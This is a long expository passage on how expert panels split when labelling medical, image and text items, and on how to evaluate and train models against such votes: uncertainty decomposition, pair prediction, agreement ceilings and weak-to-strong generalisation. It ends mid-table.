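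Rechecking only the items where a model and an answer key disagree can raise the model's score but can't lower it. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 items, and reviewers find that the model was right on six of the other ten and the key on four. The recheck raises the model's score from 90 to 96. But if the model and the key are both wrong on five of the 90 items where they agree, the model's true score is 91. Reviewers miss those five errors because they don't examine the items where the model and the key agree.

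The bias affects the key equally. The key seems to have scored 94 but really scored 89, so the model leads by two points either way. If the reviewers are impartial, checking only the disagreements is therefore enough to show which of the two is more accurate, but not how often the model is right. The lead in this example is also weak evidence, because if the model and the key were equally accurate, ten disagreements would still split at least six to four in the model's favour 38% of the time.

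On a yes-or-no question, the model and the key always agree when both are wrong, whereas on a question with many possible answers, two independent mistakes will rarely coincide, so a match is stronger evidence of truth. This favours Theoria's 96 matches, most of which were on mathematics. Mistakes can still coincide if they have a common origin, such as a false claim that the question's author and the model both found in the same source.

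Assuming that the model's errors are independent of the key's also gives a rough estimate of how many they should share. If the model is wrong on 9% of yes-or-no items and the key on 11%, both should be wrong on about one item in 100. Five in 100 would suggest that the errors have a common source. A common source is likely if the model was trained on answers from the panel that wrote the key, and its score will then be inflated most where it has copied the panel's errors.

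The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements with the same care. In the example, if reviewers checked 30 of the 90 agreed items and found two errors, they would estimate six errors among the 90 and lower the score from 96 to 90. Finding no errors in the sample would be only limited evidence that the experts made no shared errors, because if there were five among the 90 items, a sample of 30 would miss them all about 12% of the time.

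### Items that outside checks cannot reach

Some answers are unknown only because of how people handle the case. When a patient gets antibiotics at once, nobody finds out whether she had pneumonia, but a hospital could give a random sample of such patients a CT scan before treatment. Other answers can never be recovered, so even if a model were right about where the two siblings' piano stood, nobody could show it.

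When experts apply different standards, an outside check can settle disagreements about the facts but not about which standard to apply. If one physician puts the woman's risk of a heart attack at 0.5% and another puts it at 3%, following 2,000 similar patients would show which estimate is closer, because the first predicts about ten heart attacks and the second about sixty. The comparison would have to allow for early treatment, which could prevent some heart attacks. But if both physicians accept the 0.5% estimate and differ only in how much risk they tolerate, both expect about ten heart attacks, and seeing that number would give neither a reason to change her advice.

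Some categories exist only in expert judgment. No laboratory test can detect sarcasm in an Amazon review, although the reviewer could say what she meant. Nobody can ask the people who told a Sumerian myth what function a passage served, and a modern researcher invented the labels for those functions, so any reference answer will be someone's interpretation.

Ambiguous wording is the hardest to notice, because an outside check can succeed on one reading without showing that there was another. Saldivar and Slivinski prove a version of this limit for their system, Theoria. If a model misreads "at most" as "at least" at the start, or gradually changes a term's meaning between steps, every step can still pass a judge that sees only the steps. Theoria has a separate judge that compares the starting point with the question, but it can misread the question in the same way.

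Such checks also cover some subjects better than others. On 65 questions from GPQA Diamond, Theoria certified all seven answers in general physics but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry. It declined 26 correct answers, mostly because their reasoning didn't fit into steps that a judge could check. A declined answer may therefore be wrong, ambiguous or hard to break into such steps.

When a judge objects that an answer relies on an unstated convention, Theoria can add the convention as an explicit assumption if practitioners would normally take it for granted and a published source supports it. The certificate then covers the answer under that convention. For the chest X-ray of the woman from the car crash, Theoria would certify "yes, if pneumonia means an appearance on the film". A doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics would need the answer to the other question.

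## Using a stronger model to judge the split

When no scan, proof or published source can settle an item, a panel could turn to a model that answers such items better than any of its members. A model that learned from those same experts could still do this, because a model that imitates many people can outperform each of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) cites a chess model that reached a rating of 1500 after training on games by players rated 1000.

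The researchers studied how this happens by inventing a world of people and places. Each simulated expert believed some true and some false claims about this world and wrote short paragraphs based on those beliefs. The researchers trained small language models on the paragraphs and tested the models on the true facts.

A model can outperform the experts it learns from if their errors cancel out. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any question, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones. The model was this accurate only when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert. But always giving the most probable answer hides ambiguity, because if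 experts split 60–40 between two valid answers, the model always gives the more popular one.

Another way is to learn each subject from the people who know it. In a second experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model got nearly everything right. Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for this in the case of two experts, a and b, and a model that reproduces their mixture of answers. The model can beat both only if

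average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

where r is how well an expert does on an item and g is the share of the answers to that item that come from that expert. On a panel where everyone answers every item, gₐ − g_b is always zero, so the model gains nothing in this way. A hospital could restore some of the signal by letting radiologists skip films outside their specialty.

A model can also combine facts when no single expert knows them all. One expert might know which country a woman was born in, and another might know that country's capital. On questions that needed two such facts, a model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It scored more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

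### When the experts share a mistake

Errors that everyone makes do not cancel out. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, and suggest that a model can still succeed if people write more about what they know. That may not be enough. Suppose one specialist is right about a topic 95% of the time, and 99 other people are each right 5% of the time and otherwise believe the same falsehood. In the experiment's strictest setting, how often people mention a fact matches their accuracy on that topic, so the specialist mentions it 95% of the time and the others 5% each. On average, the training data then contains the falsehood 4.7 times for every 1.15 times it contains the truth, and the model learns the falsehood.

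The paper's main text describes replacing true facts with random false ones, not giving many experts the same false belief. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can find the specialist among scattered errors, but weak evidence that it can do so when many experts share an error. If all five radiologists on a panel learned to read a harmless shadow as pneumonia, a model could not learn from their answers that the shadow was harmless.

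### Uncertainty that knowledge can remove

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it and aleatoric if it would not. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. Someone who can't finish "Vänern is the largest lake in…" lacks a fact. But "Vänern is…" can continue in many ways, and even a perfect model could not be sure which one a writer chose.

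Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the information available. If a model has only a chest film taken before an infection could show, its uncertainty about pneumonia is aleatoric, but a CT scan would remove it. Reasoning can also change the classification, as it did for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Expert error corresponds to epistemic uncertainty, and an information gap corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty until somebody supplies more information. Ambiguity and differences of standard fit these categories less well. They resemble aleatoric uncertainty because more medical knowledge won't remove them, but specifying the intended reading or the cut-off resolves them immediately.

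Some methods skip these distinctions and treat every split as aleatoric. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, write that inconsistency among experts "directly reflects the irreducible ambiguity in the labeling task". They train several models on the same task and divide the total uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer into two parts:

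total = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is model i's probability of yes and p̄ is the average over the models. The first term measures how much the models differ, which counts as epistemic uncertainty, and the second measures the average uncertainty of the individual models, which counts as aleatoric. If two models both give 60%, the terms are 0 and 0.24. If one gives 100% and the other 20%, the average is still 60%, but the terms are 0.16 and 0.08.

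Khalin and colleagues estimate the second term with models trained on the experts' votes. On four medical tasks, their uncertainty estimates were 7% to 50% better than those of the next-best method. The estimates are used to choose which cases a doctor should check again. The reason the first doctors disagreed matters little for that purpose, but it matters a great deal if the goal is to surpass those doctors. If two of five radiologists overlooked a patch behind the heart, the method would learn that the film is inherently uncertain, even though a better radiologist could be sure. The HealthBench results are also evidence against treating splits as irreducible uncertainty, because medical uncertainty alone hardly raised the split rate.

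### Predicting what a larger model would know

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues tried to detect epistemic uncertainty by using a larger model as a stand-in for better knowledge. They gave the same text to a 7-billion-parameter model and a 65-billion-parameter model, and used entropy to measure how unsure each was about the next word or piece of a word. Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain, 1 bit when two options are equally likely and 2 bits when four are.

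They then selected places where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. If the large model was nearly certain there, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model was about as uncertain as the small one, they labelled it aleatoric. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the small model's internal activity alone.

On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 55% for a rule based only on the small model's entropy. Without further training, the probe scored 72% on computer code, 70% on parliamentary proceedings and 80% on question-and-answer forums. These tests left out places where the large model's entropy was intermediate, and including them lowered accuracy on Wikipedia to about 75%. The small model's activity therefore carries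 some information about whether an answer is knowable, even when the model doesn't have the answer.

A panel could apply the same idea to its items by training a probe on questions that were hard for an older model and easy for a newer one. The probe might identify the splits that more knowledge would settle. But the labels come from the larger model's confidence, which can mislead in either direction. If both models know too little, the method labels the item aleatoric. Two models from 2020 would probably have been unsure about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the method would have grouped it with the unanswerable questions. And if the larger model has memorised an exam's answer key, including its mistakes, its confidence in the wrong answers will look like knowledge.

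The larger model can also be certain because it interpreted the question in only one way. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that language models often commit to an arbitrary interpretation of an ambiguous question. Their measured uncertainty was lower on such questions than on questions they got wrong. If a large model always interprets "Does this film show pneumonia?" as a question about the film's appearance, it may answer with confidence, and a probe trained on that confidence would classify the question as one that knowledge can settle. Some models did better when prompted to express their uncertainty in words.

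The strongest model available has no larger model to learn from, so Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues tried a test that needs only one model. They put one of the model's own guesses in front of the text and checked whether the model repeated it. They expected a model to copy the guess if it lacked a fact, and to copy less if many continuations were genuinely possible. The test identified the large model's label 66% to 68% of the time with the same pair of models, but did no better than chance with another family of models.

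### Two answers to the same item

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure gaps in a model's knowledge without using a larger model. The method requires two independent answers to each item.

Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of heads for every coin in a bag. The coins may all be fair, or half may land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, with no way for the model to tell them apart. One flip per coin gives about half heads in both cases, so the model's prediction looks equally good, but two flips per coin reveal the difference.

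| | All coins fair | Half biased to heads, half to tails |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 25% | 41% |
| Two tails | 25% | 41% |
| One of each | 50% | 18% |
| Chance of heads after one head | 50% | 82% |

With fair coins, seeing the first flip doesn't help to predict the second. With biased coins it helps a lot, because it tells the model something about the coin that it didn't know. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who peeks at a classmate's answer, which only helps a student who didn't know. They compute

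V = P(heads) × (P(heads after one head) − P(heads))

For the fair coins, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5), or 0. For the biased coins, it is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5), or 0.16. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, the gap between the model's 50% and each coin's real 90% or 10%. Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the average squared error of the model's probabilities, provided the model's predictions for pairs match how often those pairs occur.

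The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label. A model trained on pairs of answers estimated its squared error at 0.054, and the true figure was 0.052. A group of eight ordinary models, whose uncertainty was measured by how much they differed, estimated 0.014 when the true figure was 0.053. When the researchers made the images harder by scrambling part of them and adding categories, the pair-trained model's estimate rose to 0.153 and its true error to 0.150. The group's estimate stayed at 0.014, while its true error rose to 0.148.

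*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to more than two answers per item. In its example, a model gives a 50% chance that a bone on an X-ray needs a cast. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan with that prediction shows whether doctors disagree about individual scans, or agree on each one while the model can't tell the scans apart. More opinions per scan give a more precise estimate of how much the doctors disagree. The guarantee applies to the average over all scans that get the same prediction, not to any single scan.

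### What pair prediction misses in a panel

Suppose a model has learned that radiologists split 60–40 on a certain film. Knowing one radiologist's answer doesn't help it predict another's, so V is 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.6), or 0. The model has nothing more to learn about how radiologists answer on this film. V is 0 whether the 40% overlooked a patch behind the heart or take "pneumonia" to mean something else, because the model learned to predict votes and the votes are the same in both cases.

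Johnson and colleagues call an answer a statistical hallucination if the people the model imitates would never give it. A mistake that 40% of radiologists make does not count, so a model that never hallucinates in this sense may still give a wrong diagnosis 40% of the time.

Training on CT results instead of votes would give the model actual outcomes to learn from, but Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues point out that a health outcome happens only once per patient, so there is no second independent answer. Assuming that a second result would always match the first amounts to assuming that every item has one correct answer, and the panel wanted to find out whether that is true.

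The answers in each pair also have to be independent. If two radiologists confer before answering, they will agree even on films that divide the profession. One answer will then help predict the other, and V will make the model appear to be missing something when it isn't.

### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

If a model's uncertainty matched human disagreement, a panel could at least use it to identify items likely to divide its members. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested this with eight image-recognition models on two sets of pictures, FER+ and CIFAR-10H. In FER+, up to ten people had labelled the emotion on each of 3,572 faces. They counted humans and models as aligned on a picture if both groups were unanimous or both were divided.

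| | FER+ | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| Both unanimous | 22.8% | 33.1% |
| Both divided | 38.5% | 13.9% |
| People divided, models unanimous | 33.5% | 50.4% |
| People unanimous, models divided | 5.2% | 2.6% |

Alignment was 61% on FER+ and 47% on CIFAR-10H. If the models' unanimity were unrelated to people's, the figures would have been about 47% and 40%. The models' confidence was also a weak guide to human disagreement, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.55.

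Singh and Pakrashi regard the pictures that divided people but not models as a critical failure, because an automatic system would decide them without asking anyone. For CIFAR-10H that is too harsh, because most of these pictures probably had one correct answer, which the models gave and some of the people missed. The models gave the reference label for all but eight of these 5,044 pictures. With 51 people per picture, one slip is enough to make a picture count as divided. If everyone slipped on 2% of pictures, all 51 would agree on only 36% of them, which is the share the study found. Slips are not the whole explanation, since people confused similar animals, such as deer and horses, more than others.

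The same argument is weaker for FER+, because the reference label is the majority's opinion of a face and the person photographed may have felt something else. Singh and Pakrashi also reply that in real use nobody knows the right answer in advance, so users of a confident model get no warning when the doubt is genuine.

Training explains part of the mismatch. If a model is trained on one label per picture, its training data doesn't show how many people disagreed with that label. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025), the uncertainty of models trained on majority labels for emotion, sentiment and hate speech had a correlation of about 0.2 at best with annotators' disagreement. For models trained on the full votes, the correlation was still only 0.29 to 0.375.

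On a simpler task, training on votes worked better. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), 480 people labeled handwritten digits and ambiguous computer-generated digits. Models trained on people's answers were unsure about the same images as people were, while models trained on computer-generated labels were not. On the generated digits, people's most common answer differed from the computer's label about a third of the time. So a model's estimate of which images are ambiguous can be a poor substitute for asking people. But a model trained on people's answers will also be unsure where people disagree only because some of them made a mistake.

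### Marking its own work

One could have a stronger model review a panel's splits and decide which experts were wrong. The obvious objection is that this uses the model's judgment as the standard for testing that same judgment.

Suppose a panel answers 1,000 yes-or-no items with one correct answer each, and its majority is wrong on 100. A model disagrees with the majority on 120 items and is right on 80 of them. If the hospital replaces the majority's answer with the model's on all 120, the number of errors in the reference answers falls from 100 to 60. But the model now scores 100% against them, although it is right on only 94% of the items. A second review by the same model would find nothing to correct, and the next model trained on these answers would learn the 60 errors, 40 of which the majority had not made.

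Circular review can therefore improve the answers, but it can't measure how good they are. Measuring that takes evidence from outside the review, and each source of such evidence leaves some questions unanswered.

Outcomes and proofs are the best evidence where they exist. A hospital needs them for only a random sample of items, as long as the sample includes items on which the model and the panel agree. But outside checks can be uncertain too. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that even examining tissue under a microscope, the standard way to confirm a skin diagnosis, produces only moderate agreement.

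A second model is cheaper, but it may share the first one's mistakes. In Singh and Pakrashi's study, people disagreed about some of the FER+ faces, and for 103 of these, all eight models agreed on a label that differed from the reference label. Either most of the people misread those faces or all eight models made the same error, and a ninth model trained on the same pictures would not help us determine which. Models and experts can also fail on the same items. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that dermatologists were much less accurate on skin images that AI models had misclassified. If that holds for other tasks, a model will be least reliable on many of the items where a panel most needs help.

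The model can instead give a reason and leave the verdict to the experts. If it marks a patch behind the heart and the radiologists who said no withdraw their answers, the evidence that they were wrong no longer depends on trusting the model. Even in 2024, almost half of GPT-4's top 100 suspected errors in the VariErr data were labels that the annotators had withdrawn. But experts sometimes accept a fluent but bad argument, and they can't check a reason they don't understand. That will happen more often the further the model surpasses the panel.

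A panel can check a verdict of ambiguity by clarifying the question. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method that collects ten answers to a question from one model and attributes the model's uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. When the researchers clarified the questions, uncertainty fell most where the method had attributed it to ambiguity and least where it had attributed it to missing knowledge, as expected if the labels were right. But the method works only when the answers vary. A model that settles on one reading of an ambiguous question will give the same answer ten times, so no one will see a need to clarify the question.

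A hospital can also test the judge before using it by mixing in old films where a later scan proved the majority wrong, and old questions that their authors confirmed have two meanings. The judge passes if it rejects the majority's answer on the films and declines to choose a single answer to the questions. The old items must not have been in the model's training data, because it may then only reproduce the known result. They are also probably easier than the rest, since somebody has already found what was wrong with them, so a judge that does well on them may still miss errors that nobody has found yet.

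## When a model should reproduce the split and when it should resolve it

Even after a panel knows why it split, it has to decide how a model should answer the item and what the model should learn if the item goes into its training data. A single answer is appropriate when some experts made an error, but misleading when several answers are valid.

### A response for each cause

| Cause | What the model should do | Example |
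|---|---|---|
| Expert error | Give the correct answer and point to the evidence | "Yes, there is a patch behind the heart." |
| Information gap | Ask for the missing fact, or say how the answer depends on it | "This film is too early to show an infection. Another in two days could." |
| Ambiguity | List the readings and answer each one | "The film has the appearance of pneumonia, but the cause is probably a bruise." |
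| Difference of standard | Report the spread, the reasons and the answer under each standard | "Her risk is about 0.5%. Physicians who accept 1% would let her wait, and those who accept 0.1% would not." |

A panel can disagree on one item for several reasons, and the model should correct any errors before it reports a spread. If one physician advises the emergency department because he misread the woman's blood test, his vote should not count towards the spread, because it doesn't reflect how much risk physicians accept.

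Raters who agree on what information is missing can still have different standards for what to do without it. This happened in two of the AcuityBench cases that Linzmayer and colleagues gave to both GPT-5.4 and a reviewing physician. In one, a patient had hit their head and had pupils of different sizes. Both thought the answer depended on whether the difference was new, but GPT-5.4 advised monitoring at home and the physician advised the emergency department. In the other, a woman had walked through a doorway near a bat. Both wanted to know whether the bat could have touched her, but this time GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department and the physician chose home.

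The test required a single level of urgency, but in a real conversation a model could ask the patient whether their pupils had always differed. If the patient didn't know, the model would still need a rule for how cautious to be, and more medical knowledge would not provide one.

### When the cause is uncertain

Often a panel can only estimate how likely it is that an item has one correct answer within reach. Call this probability q. If the model gives a single answer to an open question, the user gets false certainty, at a cost F. If it reproduces the split on a closed question, it passes on the experts' errors, at a cost E. A single answer is the better choice when qE is greater than (1 − q)F, which means when

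q > F / (E + F)

E depends on how much better the model is than the panel. Suppose that on closed items, doctors who follow the panel's split misdiagnose 30% of the time, and doctors who follow the model's answer misdiagnose 10% of the time. If a wrong diagnosis does 10 units of harm, the single answer prevents 2 units per closed item. If false certainty also does 2 units of harm, the model should give a single answer when q is above 50%. If doctors who follow the model are instead wrong 25% of the time, its answer prevents only 0.5 units, and q has to be above 80%. A model that is wrong more often than the panel should never override it.

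Earlier items of the same kind can provide an estimate of q. If CT scans for 50 split films showed that skilled readers could have found the answer on 40 of them, 80% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next split film. HealthBench suggests a lower figure for health conversations, where missing context and unclear phrasing accounted for more splits than medical uncertainty did.

A model that talks to a user can reduce both harms by giving its answer with the reason for doubt, such as "yes, there is a faint patch behind the heart, which two of five radiologists did not count". This takes more of the user's attention and isn't always possible. Software that sends patients to one of two queues has to choose. A trainer who needs a target for each item also has to choose, but can leave an item out if the cause of the split is unclear.

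### What training on votes rewards

Trainers usually score a model's probabilities with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. If the share of experts who chose answer c is p(c) and the model gives it probability m(c), the average loss over the panel is

−Σ p(c) log m(c) = H(p) + D(p‖m)

H(p) is the entropy of the votes, which the model can't change. D(p‖m) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the vote shares. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest loss by reproducing the vote shares.

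Suppose 60% of radiologists see pneumonia on a film.

| Model's probability of pneumonia | Average loss against the votes |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 1.23 |
| 5% | 1.82 |

This calculation depends only on the experts' votes, not on whether the patient has pneumonia. Even if the patient has it, a model that is 95% sure of pneumonia has nearly twice the loss of a model that copies the votes. If the patient does not have it, a model that recognizes the majority's mistake has the highest loss of all. Log loss against expert votes therefore cannot reward a model for being more accurate than the panel. Training on the majority's answer has the same problem whenever the majority is wrong.

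Abreu and colleagues found in a simulation that a model that has copied the votes can still be right more often than a single expert if it always gives its most probable answer. But on this film that answer would be the majority's.

### The case for training on the votes

For open questions, the trainer may want the model to reproduce the split in votes. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators "legitimately disagree", the distribution of their answers is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of it.

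In each pair of small classifiers, one was trained on the full vote shares and the other on the majority answer, with everything else the same. The data were 3,113 ChaosNLI items, 3,700 texts rated for politeness by about seven people each, and 1,103 pictures from CIFAR-10H.

| | KL divergence, majority answers | KL divergence, vote shares | Accuracy, majority answers | Accuracy, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
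| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H pictures | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

The paper reports an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but that figure is for the image dataset alone. The reductions for the other two datasets are 13% and 16%, so the average is about 20%. The uncertainty of models trained on vote shares also matched human disagreement more closely, although on ChaosNLI the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.28.

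The lower divergence is almost guaranteed, since one classifier in each pair trained on the quantity the test measured. The higher accuracy on ChaosNLI is better evidence, because both classifiers had to predict the majority answer there. It suggests that vote shares contain useful information that a single label loses, even when the goal is only to predict the majority answer.

The argument depends on the word "legitimately", and the experiments do not test it. Singh and colleagues write that a model reporting 60% confidence on an ambiguous item is more valuable than one that falsely claims 100%. That is true of the urgency item if the 60% describes physicians' advice and not the woman's chance of a heart attack. If two of five radiologists overlooked a patch, 60% is the misleading figure. ChaosNLI probably contains both kinds of item, since annotators withdrew some labels in the VariErr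 review.

### The agreement trap

Developers often show that a model has reached or passed expert level by comparing how often it agrees with an expert to how often two experts agree with each other. A higher rate for the model looks like evidence that it has surpassed the panel.

If experts independently get each yes-or-no fact right 70% of the time, two experts agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a perfect model agrees with an expert 70% of the time. The same agreement rates occur on questions with two valid answers if each expert independently chooses the more popular answer 70% of the time and the model always gives that answer.

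| | Facts, with a perfect model | Two valid answers, with a model that always gives the popular one |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 58% | 58% |
| Model agrees with one expert | 70% | 70% |
| Model agrees with the majority of five experts | 84% | 84% |

The model in the last column has learned which answer is popular and leaves out the other, equally good answer, so it has not surpassed any of the experts.

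*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes a simulation in which a model agreed with two annotators more than they agreed with each other, even though no item had a correct answer. Each item had a number x, and each simulated annotator said yes with a probability that rose with x. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels, tested it on 100 new items, and repeated the procedure 100 times. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the shares of each rater's yes answers that the other also marked yes. The model scored 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other.

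The model did better because it always gave the likelier answer, while the annotators' answers varied. Richie and colleagues concluded in their title that agreement between annotators does not limit how well a model can score. The same simulation also shows that a model can score above that level without knowing more than the annotators.

In *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers*, Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find arousals, brief shifts in brain activity during sleep that resemble waking. They tested it on 50 recordings from Iceland that ten specialists from seven sleep centres had each marked. The model's median F1 score against the specialists was 0.61, and the specialists' median score against each other was 0.57.

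According to AJMC's *Deep Learning Model Matches Expert Agreement in Sleep Arousal Scoring* (2026), the model scored 0.74 against the majority of the specialists, who themselves scored 0.73. Of the arousals that the model missed, 89.1% were ones that only a minority of specialists had marked. AJMC takes this as a sign that the model errs on the cases that divide people and has no systematic fault. But a model that had learned only what most specialists mark would produce the same figures, and it would also miss any real arousal that only the most careful specialists noticed. The researchers' measurements of the brain signals are better evidence that the model detects something physical. The frequencies that define an arousal were stronger in the arousals it marked than in those it missed, even when the same number of specialists had marked them.

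#### A stricter test with the same weakness

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) proved that the average expert's accuracy is at most the square root of the rate at which two experts agree, and that a model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the panel's combined answer. If the model's minimum is higher than the experts' maximum, the model is more accurate than the average expert.

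In the example, the square root of 0.58 is 0.76, so the experts are right at most 76% of the time. The strict version of the bound also counts each expert's agreement with herself, which raises it to 81% for a panel of five. The perfect model agrees with the majority of five experts 84% of the time and passes the test. The model that always gives the more popular of two valid answers also passes, because its figures are identical.

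The proofs assume that each item has one correct answer. They also assume that when one expert is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual, and that where the panel's combined answer is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. A model that has learned the panel's shared mistakes violates the last assumption. Xu and colleagues concluded that some models already surpassed human annotators at judging sentiment and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the second task, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that opinions clustered around two answers for a fifth of the items, so some models may have passed the test by knowing the popular reading.

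### When disagreeing with the teacher is a gain

A model trained on a weaker teacher's answers will differ from the teacher on some items, and the trainer wants to know whether those differences are improvements. When the student ends up better than the teacher, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation. Collin Burns and colleagues named the effect in 2023, when they trained GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-2, but less accurate than when it trained on true answers.

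Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a condition under which the student must improve. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's after training. Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where both errors are average squared differences from the truth. The gain is therefore at least as large as the misfit.

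Suppose two patients have the same relevant test results, and each has a true risk of 5%. The teacher, a tired physician, puts the risks at 3% and 9% because of details that don't matter. The student has learned from earlier data to ignore those details, so it gives both patients the same number. The number closest to the teacher's two answers is their average, 6%.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average squared difference |
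|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher against the truth | 3 against 5 | 9 against 5 | 10 |
| Student against the teacher | 6 against 3 | 6 against 9 | 9 |
| Student against the truth | 6 against 5 | 6 against 5 | 1 |

The error fell from 10 to 1, and the gain of 9 equals the misfit. The student improved without access to the true answers because it could not represent part of the teacher's error.

The proof treats the teacher's answers, the student's answers and the truth as three points, with squared error as squared distance. The student moves to the reachable point closest to the teacher. If the student can also reach the truth and every point on the straight line to it, the angle at the student's point is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

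This requires four things:

- The answers are numbers, and squared error measures the mistakes.
- The student finds the best fit to the teacher's answers that it can express.
- The set of rules it can express is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two rules in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
- The true rule is in that set.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version in which the student can only come close to the truth and sees a limited number of the teacher's answers. It adds error terms that shrink as the student can get closer to the truth and sees more answers. Those terms can matter. For one set of predictions about molecules, the teacher's error minus the misfit was negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

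In simulations, the gain in accuracy almost exactly equaled the misfit, and tasks such as predicting the properties of molecules gave similar results. But when the researchers swapped the roles, giving the student the poorer understanding of the data, the misfit matched the loss in accuracy instead. The size of a disagreement therefore doesn't show who is right. A hospital whose model disagrees with the panel on 10% of films needs other evidence that the model can represent the truth.

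The theorem also doesn't protect against mistakes that the student can express. If the teacher had put both patients at 9%, perhaps because a textbook overstated the risk, the student would have predicted 9% too, and both the misfit and the gain would have been zero.

#### No gain on an open question

Suppose the target is the panel's opinion. Of all physicians, 30% would send the first patient to the emergency department and 90% would send the second, and the student must predict those shares. The teacher's error is zero by definition. If the student predicts 60% for both patients, it is off by 30 points each time, and the whole misfit is error. The theorem's inequality no longer applies, because the student cannot produce the true shares. If it could, it would match them exactly, with no misfit and no gain.

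How far a model should depart from the panel therefore depends on why the panel split. According to Charikar and colleagues, Burns's team got better results when they added terms to the training objective that made the student copy its teacher less closely. That helps when the teacher makes errors. On the urgency item, the same terms would push the model to replace a real spread of opinion with its own preference.

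#### From numbers to categories

Most panels choose between categories, and *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to that case. Its guarantee requires the student to minimise a KL divergence weighted by its own probabilities, rather than by the teacher's as in ordinary training. The student also has to combine the outputs of many classifiers, 100 for example, to make the set of possible rules nearly convex. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a model trained on expert votes in the ordinary way. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) reaches a related result without requiring a convex set, and finds that a greater misfit can indicate a larger gain.

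Reversing the divergence doesn't by itself stop a student from copying its teacher. For vote shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the reversed divergence is zero when the model matches the votes and 0.51 when it puts everything on the top answer, so Singh and colleagues are wrong to state that it is lowest in the second case. In either direction, a student flexible enough to match every vote will copy its teacher completely, so the gain comes from limits on what the student can express.

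### Scoring by level of agreement

When reference answers come from a vote, even an expert will often miss the majority answer on items where the panel split. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, model a new expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If three of five experts chose the majority answer, a sixth expert from the same population should match it about 60% of the time. Over 100 such items, the chance that this expert matches at least 80 is about 1 in 60,000. A random guesser would match half, so an expert and a guesser score nearly alike on badly split items.

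The researchers tested the idea on CheXpert, which includes 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read for nine findings. Three other radiologists had read the same X-rays, and the researchers added four AI models. The table shows how accurately Google's Gemini 3 and the three radiologists, on average, spotted devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Vote among the five radiologists | Films | Gemini 3 | Other radiologists |
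|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 62% | 67% |
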